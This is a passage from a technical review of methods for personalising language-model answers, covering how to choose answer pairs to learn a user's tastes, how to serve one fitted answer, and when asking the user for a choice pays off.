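AMPLe chooses pairs by binary search. It looks for a pair where the weights that favour the first answer have about half of the total probability, so either choice counts against about half of the possibilities. This differs from looking for a pair where the user is equally likely to choose either answer. Two identical chicken dishes would meet that criterion, because users would choose between them at random, but the choice would reveal nothing about their weights.

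Two nearly identical dishes are still a problem for AMPLe, because its rule depends only on which answer scores higher under each set of weights, not by how much. If one chicken dish is slightly spicier than the other, the pair can split the possible sets of weights evenly, although Nora would hardly notice the difference. Oh and colleagues recognise that people make mistakes when two answers are similar, but their rule doesn't avoid such pairs. A developer could fix this by requiring a minimum difference between the answers.

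In tests with simulated users, answers based on AMPLe's estimates beat answers based on random pairs 76% of the time when both used the update above. With an ordinary Bayesian update, binary search won only 48% of the time. Oh and colleagues show that the ordinary update can push the estimated weights towards extremes, such as putting all the weight on humour. So choosing better pairs may not help if the update misestimates the weights from the user's picks.

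### Building the pair while writing it

UserAlign and AMPLe choose from answers that already exist. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, create the pair as the language model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. T-POP trains a small reward model on the user's picks and uses it to guide both answers at every token:

- For the first answer, T-POP chooses the token with the highest sum of the language model's probability and the weighted reward.
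- For the second answer, it adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger when a token would make the second answer differ from the first in a way that earlier pairs have not tested.

The bonus uses almost the same formula as PReF's uncertainty. T-POP has no base functions, so it instead uses the gradient of the reward model, which is how much the predicted reward would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. After each pick, T-POP retrains the reward model on all of the user's picks. When the learning phase ends, it writes only one answer, without the bonus.

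This avoids a pool of similar dishes and needs no data from other users, but it has to learn everything from one person. In Qu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o played a user who wanted one quality, such as conciseness. Scores rose most sharply in the first 20 picks and peaked after 40 to 60, which is more than most users will make. The main experiments compare T-POP with other ways of personalising but not with showing random pairs, so they don't show how much the bonus contributes.

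### Looking ahead when every pair counts

The methods so far treat pairs as test questions. For CODuel, the tutoring method, each pair is also the student's answer, so a pair that teaches the system a lot can be a bad one to show. CODuel scores each of the 15 possible pairs of teaching styles as

expected regret now + questions left × expected regret per question after the pick

and shows the pair with the lowest total. Both answers count towards the regret. To estimate the second term, CODuel imagines each possible pick, updates how likely the student is to belong to each group, finds the best pair for each of the 16 most recent questions, and averages the regret. This is a one-step lookahead, because it considers what the system would learn from the next pick but not from any later ones.

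Suppose a new student is equally likely to have Nora's tastes or Tom's. A greedy rule, which minimises only immediate regret, would show the short and medium answers.

| Pair | Expected regret now | Expected regret per later question |
|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 1.5 logits | 1.06 logits |
| Short and long | 2 logits | 0.74 logits |

Showing a short and a long answer gives up 0.5 logits more now but gains 0.32 on each later question, so a system that looks ahead chooses that pair if at least two questions remain. With 23 questions left, the predicted gain is about 7 logits. The real gain would be smaller, because a greedy system also learns from each pick and would gradually catch up.

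Lookahead hardly helped in Puech and colleagues' tests. On the simulated students they used to design CODuel, replacing lookahead with the greedy rule raised excess regret by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. On the three sets of new students, the greedy rule raised it by 3.9% for the eight hand-written profiles, lowered it by 1.4% for the students with combined traits, and made no clear difference for those with added quirks.

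### Why lookahead gained so little

CODuel's result looks surprising because PReF needed less than half as many picks when it chose pairs carefully. Different baselines explain part of the contrast. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their rule with random pairs, while Puech and colleagues compared lookahead with greedy pairs. Greedy pairs already teach the system a lot, because the six tutoring styles are deliberately different and even the two best-looking answers are rarely near-copies. Lookahead therefore had less room for improvement than PReF's rule.

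The measures differ too. Shenfeld and colleagues scored only what the system had learned, so showing the user a pair of answers they disliked didn't lower the score. CODuel is scored on both answers every time. Puech and colleagues tried two rules that explore more freely. Acting on a randomly drawn group that the student might belong to raised excess regret by 22%, and acting on an optimistic guess raised it by 13%. This suggests that the harm done by exploring is a large part of the explanation, because the extra information didn't make up for the worse answers.

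PReF can also choose a question that brings out the difference being tested and write two answers to match, while CODuel has to use the student's question and six fixed styles. These limits probably make pair selection less powerful, but they can't be the whole reason. Oh and colleagues ran AMPLe with a different user question in each round, and it still learned tastes faster than random pair selection did, although more slowly than when the question stayed the same.

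Errors in CODuel's learned groups don't explain lookahead's small gain. When Puech and colleagues gave both rules the true choice probabilities and utilities of the student profiles, lookahead's advantage was still only 0.7%. The lookahead itself may be too simple, since it accounts for what a pick would reveal about the student's group but not about how the student differs from others in that group.

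Puech and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing pairs when they compared lookahead with greedy pairs, but they scored both rules only by the regret of the pairs shown. A more direct test would also score a single answer given at the end of each session. If lookahead did much better on that final answer but not on total regret, the main reason would be the regret added by showing two answers.

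Until someone runs that test, the choice depends on what the pairs are for. If a user agrees to answer a few set-up questions, the system can choose the questions as well as the answers, and PReF's rule is a good fit. If each pair has to answer a question the user asked, showing the two best answers is a sensible default, as long as they differ noticeably.

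## Serving one answer that fits the estimated tastes

When a system stops showing pairs, it has to use its estimate of the user's tastes to produce a single answer. It can generate several answers and pick one, choose which model should answer, add the user's tastes to a model's instructions, adjust the model's output token by token, or retrain the model for that user. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. When Nora asks how a heat pump works, the system could generate ten answers and discard nine, or add "keep the answer short" to one model's instructions and generate only one.

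Fradkin and colleagues compared picking among answers, choosing a model, and steering (stating the user's tastes in the model's instructions). Their win rates below are predictions from the choice model fitted to Arena votes. Each is against one ordinary answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro unless noted otherwise.

### Generating several answers and picking one

The system sends the question to several models, or to one model several times. It measures each answer's style, grades its accuracy, calculates its utility for the user and serves the one with the highest utility. It needs the user's estimated tastes and a way to score any answer, but it doesn't have to predict what a model will write. The user can't start reading until every answer has been written and scored.

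| Answers generated | All from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Each from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 logits (55%) | 0.28 logits (55%) |
| 3 | 0.34 logits (57%) | 0.42 logits (58%) |
| 5 | 0.44 logits (58%) | 0.59 logits (61%) |
| 10 | 0.55 logits (61%) | 0.81 logits (65%) |

Five models provide nearly three quarters of the gain from ten. These figures are for a system that has an exact estimate of the user's tastes and scores every answer correctly, which is hard to achieve in practice.

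Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested how well reward models pick from a large pool of answers. A small model wrote 64 answers for each of several tasks, such as writing a headline in a particular user's style. Ma and colleagues scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with a reference text for that user, usually one the user had written. Picking the answer with the most overlap gives the largest possible gain. On each of nine datasets, the best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that gain, even though all four received information about the user. On questions that needed long answers, their picks were no better than a single random answer. General reward models score answers on qualities that most people like, which nearly all the answers in the pool already had.

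This is also difficult for large language models. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was less than 76% accurate in every subject area at identifying the answer that suited a given user. Newer models may do better.

Ma and colleagues found that scoring a pool of answers with a reward model of 8 billion parameters took about as much compute as generating the pool. They replaced the reward model with a network of a few million parameters, which takes as input the numbers that the answering model has already computed for its own text. It picked better answers than the four reward models on all nine datasets, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

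But the network's picks were hardly personal. On the three datasets Ma and colleagues checked, giving it another user's profile changed the overlap score by at most 0.0008, when typical scores were 0.17 to 0.26. The answering model had already used the user's own profile to write every answer in the pool. Once a model has a good description of the user, picking among its answers may mainly improve the general quality of the answer chosen.

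### Choosing a model before it answers

A system can avoid generating ten answers by predicting which model's answer the user will like most and querying only that model. The delay is then about the same as for any single answer. To make the prediction, the system needs records of how each model usually answers and an estimate of the user's tastes.

Fradkin and colleagues tried two kinds of prediction. The first estimates the user's tastes from their past choices, finds the model whose answers to many earlier prompts best fit those tastes, and uses that model for every question. The second predicts each model's accuracy and style from the text of the new prompt. They also combined the two in a rule that applies the user's estimated tastes to the predictions for the new prompt.

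| What the system uses | Mean gain (logits) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0.01 | 50% |
| 10 past choices | 0.05 | 51% |
| 40 past choices | 0.14 | 53% |
| 40 past choices and the prompt | 0.20 | 54% |
| The user's exact tastes and the prompt | 0.33 | 56% |
| The user's exact tastes and all ten finished answers | 0.80 | 65% |

The large drop from the last row is partly due to luck. As noted earlier, a model's answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.56 logits, about as much as the advantage the system is looking for. Suppose DeepSeek V3's answers to Nora's question are on average 0.5 logits better for her than Gemini's. A single answer from DeepSeek would then be worse than a single one from Gemini about a quarter of the time. A system that chose DeepSeek in advance would serve the worse answer in those cases, which a system that has both answers can avoid.

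Luck explains only part of the loss. Fradkin and colleagues also tested a rule that uses the user's exact tastes and each model's average utility over four answers to the same prompt. It achieved 65% of the gain available after seeing the answers, so about 35% depends on seeing them. Predictions from the prompt achieved 41%, so poor predictions account for another 24 percentage points of the loss. Using tastes learned from 40 choices lowered the figure to 25%. The split is approximate because the 65% comes from a smaller set of prompts.

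The predictions are poor because a prompt mostly indicates whether all models will answer well or badly, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Fradkin and colleagues' predictors explained 24% of the variation in each model's utility across prompts, but only 4% to 6% of the differences that could change which model is best for a prompt. Luck would limit even a perfect predictor to about 48%, so predictors could still improve a lot. Past choices are more useful because they show which model suits the user on average, and luck largely cancels out over many prompts.

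### Telling the model what the user likes

The system steers a model by turning its estimates of a user's tastes into plain instructions. Fradkin and colleagues ranked the differences between each user's style tastes and the average, then turned each difference above 0.35 logits into a fixed sentence, such as "Do not use any emojis", up to four sentences. The model then writes one answer, with almost no added delay. The system needs only tastes that it can put into words and a model that follows instructions.

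In the earlier example of a user who keeps rejecting tables, the estimated difference is 0.29 logits after one pick and 0.68 after three. The system would therefore add an instruction about tables after three picks but not after one. Tastes for length vary less in the population, so Nora would have to pick the shorter answer eight times in a row before the system added an instruction to keep answers short.

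Given the users' exact tastes, steering Gemini 2.5 Pro won 68% of the time, compared with 65% for picking among ten models' ordinary answers to the same prompts. The benefit was specific to the intended user. Judged by the average user's tastes, the steered answers won only 49% of the time against new unsteered answers from Gemini. Nearly all of the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and accuracy hardly changed. Steering has an advantage with rare features because it can add them when needed, whereas a pool of ten answers may not contain a table if few models include one by default.

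Steering also works with tastes learned from choices, although it loses part of the gain:

| Choices used to learn the tastes | Gain from steering (logits) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.71 |
| Exact tastes | 1.1 |

Estimating tastes from 40 choices therefore keeps 63% of the gain. Using tastes learned from 40 choices to pick among ten answers gains roughly 0.6 logits, though this was measured on different users and prompts. Steering gains a similar amount with only one answer.

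Steering improved all six models that Fradkin and colleagues tried, by 0.95 to 1.2 logits over each model's ordinary answers. It didn't make up for a weak model, since steered answers from Llama 4 Maverick beat ordinary Gemini answers only 54% of the time. It therefore helps to choose a good model as well as steer it. The win rates below again assume that the user's tastes are known exactly.

| Method | Answers generated | Win rate |
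|---|---|---|
| Steer Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 68% |
| Choose one of six models for the user, then steer it | 1 | 72% |
| Steer all six models and pick the best answer | 6 | 75% |
| Pick from the six steered answers and six unsteered ones | 12 | 77% |

Having more answers to pick from isn't the main reason for the 77%, because picking from two unsteered answers from each of the six models won only 65% of the time. The 72% doesn't reflect the work of choosing each user's model, for which Fradkin and colleagues compared all six models' steered answers for that user on the other 99 test prompts. A real service would need a way to predict how each model responds to a user's instructions without making so many comparisons.

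### How the value of links changes the ranking

Links account for 42% of the gain from steering Gemini, but this part of the gain is doubtful because the choice model also gives higher scores to answers with broken links. Fradkin and colleagues repeated the comparison with the value of links reduced for every user.

| Value of links | Steer Gemini | Pick among ten models' answers | Pick among steered and unsteered answers |
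|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| Half | 65% | 65% | not reported |
| Zero | 61% | 64% | 71% |

Steering is ahead of picking among ten answers only if links are worth more than about half of the estimate. Even if links are worth nothing, picking leads by just 3 points and requires generating nine more answers. Combining the two methods stays ahead of using either alone.

### Training a model to read the choices

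Fixed instructions can only express tastes that the developer has named. A language model can instead infer what a user wants from their past choices. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this on more than a million artificial choices. For each new user, the model reads a few past choices, can write a short description of the person, and then answers once, without further training for that user.

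In a test with 1,500 simulated users, a language model compared each method's answers with those of the untrained model without personalisation. The untrained model won 63% of comparisons when its prompt included the user's past choices. The trained model won 83%, or 90% when it first wrote a description of the user. The untrained model won 91% when given the user's true description. So in this test the difficult part was working out what the user was like, and even a small model could act on a good description.

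Singh and colleagues also tested the method with 50 people, who each judged answers to 11 questions. The participants preferred the personalised answers 68% of the time over the original model's answers, and 72% of the time over answers from a model trained on the same data without personalisation. The second comparison suggests that extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, a possibility that PReF's study with volunteers didn't rule out. The questions were requests for recommendations on subjects such as travel, where people want different content. The gain may be smaller for questions like Nora's about heat pumps, where people mostly want different styles.

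### Adjusting the answer token by token

A personalised reward model can also guide a single answer while the language model writes it. T-POP, the method from Qu and colleagues, does this with the rule it uses for the first answer in a pair. From the language model's most probable next tokens, it picks the one with the highest

score = probability of the token + ω × reward of the text with that token added

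where ω sets how strongly the user's tastes count. Suppose the model has explained heat pumps to Nora in two sentences. It gives a 60% probability to starting another sentence and 30% to stopping. The reward model, which has learned that she likes short answers, scores these options 0.3 and 0.8. With ω = 0, the model continues. With ω = 1, stopping wins by 1.1 to 0.9.

A large ω lets errors in the reward model outweigh the language model's probabilities. If the reward model mistakenly gives 0.9 to a nonsensical token to which the language model assigns a probability of 0.1%, that token is chosen at ω = 5 but not at ω = 1. Qu and colleagues found that scores peaked at ω = 1 and fell at 2 and 5. Cai and colleagues warn that personalised reward models are especially prone to such errors because they learn from few choices.

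T-POP generates one answer, but it must run the reward model on every candidate token. With ten candidates at each step, a 300-token answer takes 3,000 runs. T-POP also needs to control how each token is chosen, which developers can do with open-weight models but usually not with models they use through a commercial service.

In tests where GPT-4o played the user and also judged the results, T-POP's answers beat the original model's answers 94% of the time. Naming the desired quality in the prompt won 89% of the time, even though T-POP had to learn that quality from choices. For concise answers, both methods won 88% of the time, so a user like Nora would gain nothing from the extra work if the system already had a good estimate of her tastes.

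Results from related methods are mixed. Ma and colleagues used their small network to adjust only the tokens that the language model was unsure about. On seven of nine datasets, the result was about as good as the network's pick from one to four ordinary answers. On the other two, it was better than the network's pick from 64 ordinary answers in one case and worse than a single ordinary answer in the other. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested controlled decoding, in which a separate network predicts from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be. In two of its test settings, this gave Llama 3 8B no meaningful improvement with either of two general reward models, and doubling the training data didn't help. T-POP avoids this prediction by scoring the unfinished answer directly, but its reward model learns only from finished answers and may misjudge unfinished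 ones.

### Tuning a model for each user

The system can also change the answering model itself. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, do this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a fixed questionnaire, in which each question has three or four possible answers, and lists 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour.
2. A small language model scores every answer on each feature.
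3. The system fits 20 weights to the answers that the user picks.
4. The answering model writes new answers, the weights rank them, and the system trains the model on the best ones. It repeats this step several times.

Only the third step, fitting the weights, takes little computation. It took about 7 seconds for eight users on an ordinary processor, compared with 50 minutes on a graphics processor to train separate full reward models. The fourth step retrains the answering model, and the service must then store a set of changes for each user and update it when their tastes change. Once retrained, the model writes one answer without extra delay. The training can take place on the user's own device, which keeps their choices private.

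Thonet and colleagues tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o simulated ten fantasy characters choosing what to do and eight users who wanted different styles of explanation. Each supplied 64 or 50 choices for training. The table gives win rates against the original model, with a language model as the judge.

| Method | Fantasy characters | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Write several answers and pick one using the 20 weights | 72.1% | 56.6% |
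| Describe the user from their choices, then answer | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| Tune the model on its best answers (FaST) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Tune the model directly on the user's choices | 74.9% | 75.8% |

FaST beat the written description by only 1 to 4 points, a small gain for retraining a model for every user. It did much better than using the same weights to pick one of several answers. The original model's answers probably didn't vary enough to include one that fitted the user well, whereas repeated tuning moves the model towards answers it would rarely write by default.

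Other methods with a small set of weights for each user don't produce an answer by themselves. Wang and colleagues, for instance, adapt only the reward model, which the system must then use to pick an answer, guide generation or tune the language model.

### Which method to use

For most services, steering is the best place to start. It requires generating only one answer, works with models the developer can't modify, and lets the user read and correct the instructions. A developer who doubts the value of links can leave out instructions about them.

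| Budget and available models | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One answer per question, one model | Steer it |
| One answer per question, several models | Choose the model that suits the user best when steered, then steer it |
| Five or more answers per question | Steer several models and pick one answer, if the scoring is reliable |
| An open-weight model and many users' choices | Train one model to read choices and describe the user |
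| An open-weight model on the user's own device, and dozens of choices | Tune the model for that user if steering isn't enough |

Token-by-token adjustment is harder to recommend. It makes sense mainly when a developer controls an open-weight model and users' tastes are hard to describe in words. But Qu and colleagues tested it on simple qualities such as conciseness, which a developer can state in a sentence.

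## Deciding when to ask the user and when to answer directly

If Nora usually wants short answers, a system that always gives her one will get it wrong on the day she wants six paragraphs. Showing her a short and a long answer every time would let her choose the long one that day, and her choices would improve the system's later answers. But she would have more to read every day and might wait longer, and the service would have to generate a second answer.

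### When another question pays

Suppose that 60% of users want short answers and the rest want long ones. An answer scores 1 if it is the length the user wants and 0 otherwise. A user shown both picks the one they want 85% of the time, and asking them to choose subtracts c from the score.

With a new user, the best choice without asking is the short answer, which scores 0.60 on average. Asking first scores 0.85 − c, where c is the penalty for asking. Counting only this request, asking is better if c is below 0.25.

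The pick also helps with later requests. If the user picks the short answer, the probability that they like short answers rises from 60% to 89%. If they pick the long one, the probability that they like long answers rises from 40% to 79%. Either way the system should follow the pick, which will be right for 85% of users, so the average score for each later answer rises from 0.60 to 0.85. With ten later requests, asking once gains 11 × 0.25 = 2.75 over the current answer and the ten later ones. Asking would therefore be worthwhile even if the question did as much harm as two mismatched answers.

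Now suppose that on a share s of later requests the user wants the opposite of their usual length. If the system keeps serving the length they first picked, it earns

0.85 × (1 − s) + 0.15 × s = 0.85 − 0.7s

The second term covers cases where the system has the wrong idea of the user's habit but happens to be right because the user departs from it. Asking again gives 0.85 − c, so if only today's answer counts, asking is worthwhile when c is below 0.7s. If one request in five is unusual (s = 0.2), the limit is 0.14.

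| What the system knows | Serving earns | Asking earns | Asking pays today if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that 60% of users like short answers | 0.60 | 0.85 − c | c is below 0.25 |
| One pick by this user | 0.85 − 0.7s | 0.85 − c | c is below 0.7s |
| The user's habit, exactly | 1 − s | 0.85 − c | c is below s − 0.15 |

Asking becomes harder to justify as the system learns what the user usually prefers. If it knows this exactly and one request in ten is an exception, asking works less well than answering directly, even if asking carries no penalty, because the user chooses the wrong answer more often than they depart from their usual preference.

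The share s can vary between requests. If Nora asks for "a quick reminder", she almost certainly wants a short answer. If she asks about a heat pump she is about to buy, she may be equally likely to want a short or a long one. In that case, serving one answer scores 0.50 however well the system knows her habit, and asking is better if its penalty is below 0.35. A system that can recognise such requests should ask on those and serve one answer on the rest.

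### What a choice adds when the system already knows the user's tastes

The example treats 15% of picks as mistakes, but some of them may be wishes the system couldn't foresee. The Bradley-Terry model has the same ambiguity. Nora values short, medium and long answers at 2, 1.5 and 0 logits, and the model adds a random shock to each. If the shocks are real differences in what the answers are worth to her today, she gains by choosing, because she can take the shocks into account and the system can't. Compared with serving the answer that is usually better, the average gain is

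gain from choosing = log(1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the difference in utility between the two answers.

To see why, we can start with a second answer so poor that Nora never picks it, so offering it adds nothing. We then raise its utility in small steps. Each step benefits her only when she picks that answer, so it adds the size of the step times the chance she picks it, 1 / (1 + exp(gap)). Adding up these amounts until the second answer reaches its actual utility gives the formula.

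If the shocks are errors of judgement, choosing does harm instead, because the user loses the whole gap whenever they pick the worse answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) treat the shocks this way in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, a study of product recommendation systems. The average loss is gap / (1 + exp(gap)), which is never more than 0.28 logits because users lose little when they misjudge a small gap and rarely misjudge a large one.

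| Gap between the answers (logits) | Chance of picking the usually worse one | Effect of choosing if shocks are real wishes | Effect if shocks are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% | +0.47 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 27% | +0.31 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 12% | +0.13 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 5% | +0.05 | −0.14 |

These figures leave out the effort of reading, and what they mean depends heavily on how the shocks are interpreted. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, picking among ten answers using the user's exact tastes instead of the average user's gained 0.56 logits. If the shocks are real wishes, letting the user choose between two equally good answers gains more than that.

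The picks can't show whether the shocks are real wishes or errors, because both interpretations predict the same percentages. The shocks are probably a mixture of the two. If so, letting the user choose between answers 2 logits apart helps only if the shocks are real wishes at least 65% of the time. At a gap of half a logit, 29% is enough. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their shocks may be preferences or features of answers that their model leaves out. A broken link is one such feature, and a user who compares two answers can notice it.

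The formula also assumes that the two answers have independent shocks, so it gives a gain of 0.69 logits for two copies of the same answer, although the true gain is zero. Nora's short and medium answers may rely on the same example or contain the same mistake. If so, choosing between them is worth less than the 0.47 logits in the table.

### Why the best pair to offer is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under some conditions, the best pair of answers to offer a user is also the best question to ask about their tastes, provided the user receives the answer they pick. A system that shows two answers under these conditions doesn't have to choose between a pair the user will like and a pair that will reveal their tastes.

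A pair's value as an offer is the expected utility of the answer the user picks, and its value as a question is the expected utility of the best single answer the system could give after seeing the pick.

Suppose a new user is equally likely to have Nora's tastes or Tom's, which are the reverse, and picks without mistakes.

| Pair | Value as an offer | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 1.75 logits | 2 logits |
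| Short and long | 2 logits | 2 logits |

If the system offers a short and a medium answer, Nora picks the short one, worth 2 to her, and Tom picks the medium one, worth 1.5 to him. But the system can then tell them apart by their choices, so next time it can give Tom the long answer he likes best.

The proof shows that the best offer is also a best question. It takes any pair and replaces each answer with the one the system would serve to a user who had picked it. In the example, the short answer stays and the medium one becomes long. A user who chooses correctly from the new pair gets an answer at least as good for them as the one the system would have served after the old question. The new pair's value as an offer is therefore at least the old pair's value as a question, so the best offer is worth at least as much as the best question. The best offer can't be worth more, because the system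 can ask about the same pair and then serve whichever answer the user picks, so the two values are equal.

A system doesn't need to write strange answers just to test a user's taste, because each answer in the best pair is the one it would give to the people who pick it. The two answers with the highest average utility can also make a poor pair. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, half of laptop buyers care only about speed and the other half only about battery life. Two middling laptops have the highest average utility, 0.55 each, but a buyer who chooses between them gets an average utility of only 0.6. A buyer who chooses between the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life gets 1.

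Once the system has decided to show a pair, learning from the user's choice therefore involves no further trade-off. The theorem leaves out the effort of reading a second answer and any questions after the next one. It also assumes that an answer's utility stays the same over time, so it doesn't apply when a user wants detail only temporarily.

The result still holds if users make mistakes at a constant rate. If their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, Viappiani and Boutilier prove only that the best offer's value is within 0.28 logits of the best question's. That is a weak guarantee for a chatbot, where 40 picks improve later answers by only about 0.32 logits. In one of their examples, five products differ by at most 1 logit for any user, so picks are very noisy. The best question there improves the next recommendation by 0.020 logits, and the best offer by only 0.005. When they made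 the differences ten times as large, the same pair was both the best question and the best offer. Users often have only slight preferences between real answers, so a chatbot's situation may be closer to the noisy case.

### Whether the second answer counts

A rule that minimises immediate strong regret would instead show the same new user the short and medium answers, as in the earlier lookahead example, because strong regret also includes the regret from the answer the user rejects.

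*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) bases strong regret on the average of the two answers' losses, while Puech and colleagues use the sum, which only doubles the total regret. Either way, as *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) points out, strong regret is zero only if both answers are the best.

In the standard version of the problem, the system can reach zero regret by pairing the best answer with itself, which in practice means serving one answer. Puech and colleagues require two different teaching styles, so some regret is unavoidable. On the eight held-out profiles, this floor came to 779 over the 8,400 questions, or 0.74 logits per question (one unit of regret is 8 logits). CODuel, their tutoring method, had another 1,198 of regret above the floor, so the floor was 39% of its total.

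A system that always showed the best and second-best styles would have a total weak regret of zero. If the variation in picks reflected real wishes, the formula above would give a gain of at least 0.39 logits per question from letting students choose between those two styles. I wouldn't rely on that gain here, because the students are simulated and some of the variation comes from the order in which the language model saw the answers.

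The same disagreement appears with a single pair. Suppose the system has exact estimates of Nora's tastes and shows her the short and medium answers instead of giving her only the short one.

| What counts | Effect compared with serving the short answer (logits) |
|---|---|
| The answer she picks, if shocks are real wishes | +0.47 |
| The better answer on the screen (weak regret) | 0 |
| The answer she picks, if shocks are errors | −0.19 |
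| The average of both answers | −0.25 |
| Both answers (strong regret, as Puech and colleagues count it) | −0.5 |

The choice of measure also determines whether total regret has a limit. Chen and Frazier give two versions of an algorithm that tracks how many more comparisons each option has won than lost. The version for weak regret keeps the expected total below a fixed limit however long it runs. In the version for strong regret, the expected total grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and they show that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly.

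Neither measure fits a chatbot well. Weak regret leaves out the effort of reading a second answer. Strong regret adds nothing for two equally good answers, even if each is six paragraphs long, but adds a lot for a bad answer that the user rejects after one line. A more suitable measure is the utility of the answer the user picks, minus a separate penalty for reading and waiting. The first example in this section used this measure, with c as the penalty.

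### Rules for asking only when unsure

Counting this way gives a general rule. The system should ask if

(value of the picked answer − value of serving now) + later requests × value of information > cost of asking

The value of information is how much one pick is expected to improve each later answer. In the first example, it is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 for a new user. Even when the system is uncertain, a pick has no value for later requests if the system would serve the same answer whichever one the user picked. In Viappiani and Boutilier's noisy example, five of the ten possible pairs had no value for this reason.

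A system that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too soon. After one pick in the first example, a second pick either agrees with it, which changes nothing, or cancels it and returns the odds to 60:40. The second pick raises the average value of later answers only from 0.85 to 0.88. A third pick can break the tie, and raises the average to 0.94. Suppose twelve requests remain, the user's wishes don't vary, and each question asked deducts 0.3 from the total value of the answers. The second question alone gains 0.28, so it isn't worth asking, but the second and third together gain 0.89 for a deduction of 0.6. A system can avoid stopping too soon by comparing the combined gain from several questions with their total deduction.

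A simpler approach is to ask only while more than one answer could still be the best. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* does this with an algorithm called AURORA:

1. It keeps every account of the user's preferences that fits their past picks closely enough.
2. For each new request, it lists the answers that are best under at least one of those accounts.
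3. If the list has only one answer, it serves that answer without asking.
4. Otherwise, it draws two answers from the list, shows them and records the pick.

AURORA at first chooses evenly among the answers on the list, then favours those with higher estimated utility once the regret may have become large. The tolerance in the first step is wide enough to keep the true account with high probability, so if only one answer is on the list, it is very probably the best one.

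The number of questions depends on Δ, the smallest lead of the best answer over any other on any request. The paper's upper limit on this number grows roughly with 1/Δ², so halving Δ can mean four times as many questions. The paper also proves that an algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret can't always avoid this growth.

As a result, AURORA may ask most often when the answers are nearly equal and what the system could learn matters least. If users' shocks are errors, those questions waste time. If the shocks are real wishes, choosing helps users most in near-ties, although AURORA's regret doesn't count that benefit. A developer who expects many errors should set a minimum stake for asking and serve the current best answer once no rival could plausibly beat it by enough to justify a question. UserAlign's stopping threshold works this way.

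*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) studies a related problem in which a system serves one option and decides whether to ask for a rating. One example is a restaurant recommender that annoys people by asking too often. When one option is clearly best, the ratings needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of requests, so a million requests need about twice as many ratings as a thousand. When two options tie for best, a system that has to do well in every case needs more ratings, because it takes ever more evidence to tell an exact tie from a tiny lead.

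They also show that if each rating adds a fixed loss, however small, the total loss of a system that keeps asking unnecessarily grows in proportion to the number of requests. This happens if the system asks Nora on one request in twenty forever, unless her wishes vary enough that the questions prevent more loss than they add.

A fixed limit on questions is easy to explain to users, but it can waste questions. Efroni and colleagues (2021) developed a method for working within such a limit. Merlis and colleagues object that the method uses all its questions whenever it can, even after the best option is clear, and that with a large enough limit it asks every time. A limit works better as a safeguard added to a rule that decides whether a question is worth asking.

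### How long a set of questions takes to pay off

Suppose a service asks each new user to pick between two answers 40 times in a set-up session, and the time and effort of each pick is equivalent to a loss of 0.2 logits. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, 40 picks give a benefit of about 0.32 logits per later request, so it takes about 25 requests to make up for the session's total loss of 8 logits.

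That benefit requires the system to generate ten answers for every later request. The table shows the same calculation for ways of using the picks that need less computation, with the gains Fradkin and colleagues estimate for each.

| How the system uses the picks | Gain per request after 10 picks | Requests to repay 10 questions | Gain per request after 40 picks | Requests to repay 40 questions |
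|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick among ten models' answers | 0.16 logits | 12 | 0.32 logits | 25 |
| Choose one model for the user | 0.05 logits | 40 | 0.14 logits | 57 |
| Steer one model | 0.37 logits | 5 | 0.71 logits | 11 |

Steering makes up for the questions after the fewest requests, though part of its gain depends on the value of links, which is doubtful. With all three methods, asking ten questions becomes worthwhile sooner than asking forty, because the early picks reveal the most. For a system that picks among ten answers, asking the last thirty questions loses 6 logits and gains 0.16 logits on each later request, so they are worth asking only if the user will make at least 37 later requests.

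A service can seldom predict how long a new user will stay. Merlis and colleagues raise this as a general problem with asking all the questions first, since the right number depends on how long the interaction will last. One solution is to start with a few questions and ask more only if the user keeps coming back. Another is to offer each pair in response to a real request, so that the user at least gets a choice of answers in return for reading both.

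The calculation depends on the assumed burden of 0.2 logits per question. If the burden were 0.05 logits, a system that picks among ten answers would make up for 40 questions after about 6 requests. At 0.5 logits, it would need about 62 requests. I found no measurement of how much of a burden questions are to chatbot users. Fradkin and colleagues leave out cost, delay and users' reactions, and they can't convert logits into money because Arena is free to use.

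The effort of reading a second answer must vary a lot with its length. Answers in the Arena sample averaged 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, which take about two and a half minutes to read in full. A tenth of them had 81 tokens or fewer, which take about 15 seconds or less. People skim, so these times are closer to upper limits. To learn whether Nora likes examples, a system could show her two short answers, one with an example and one without, and apply what it learns to longer answers later.

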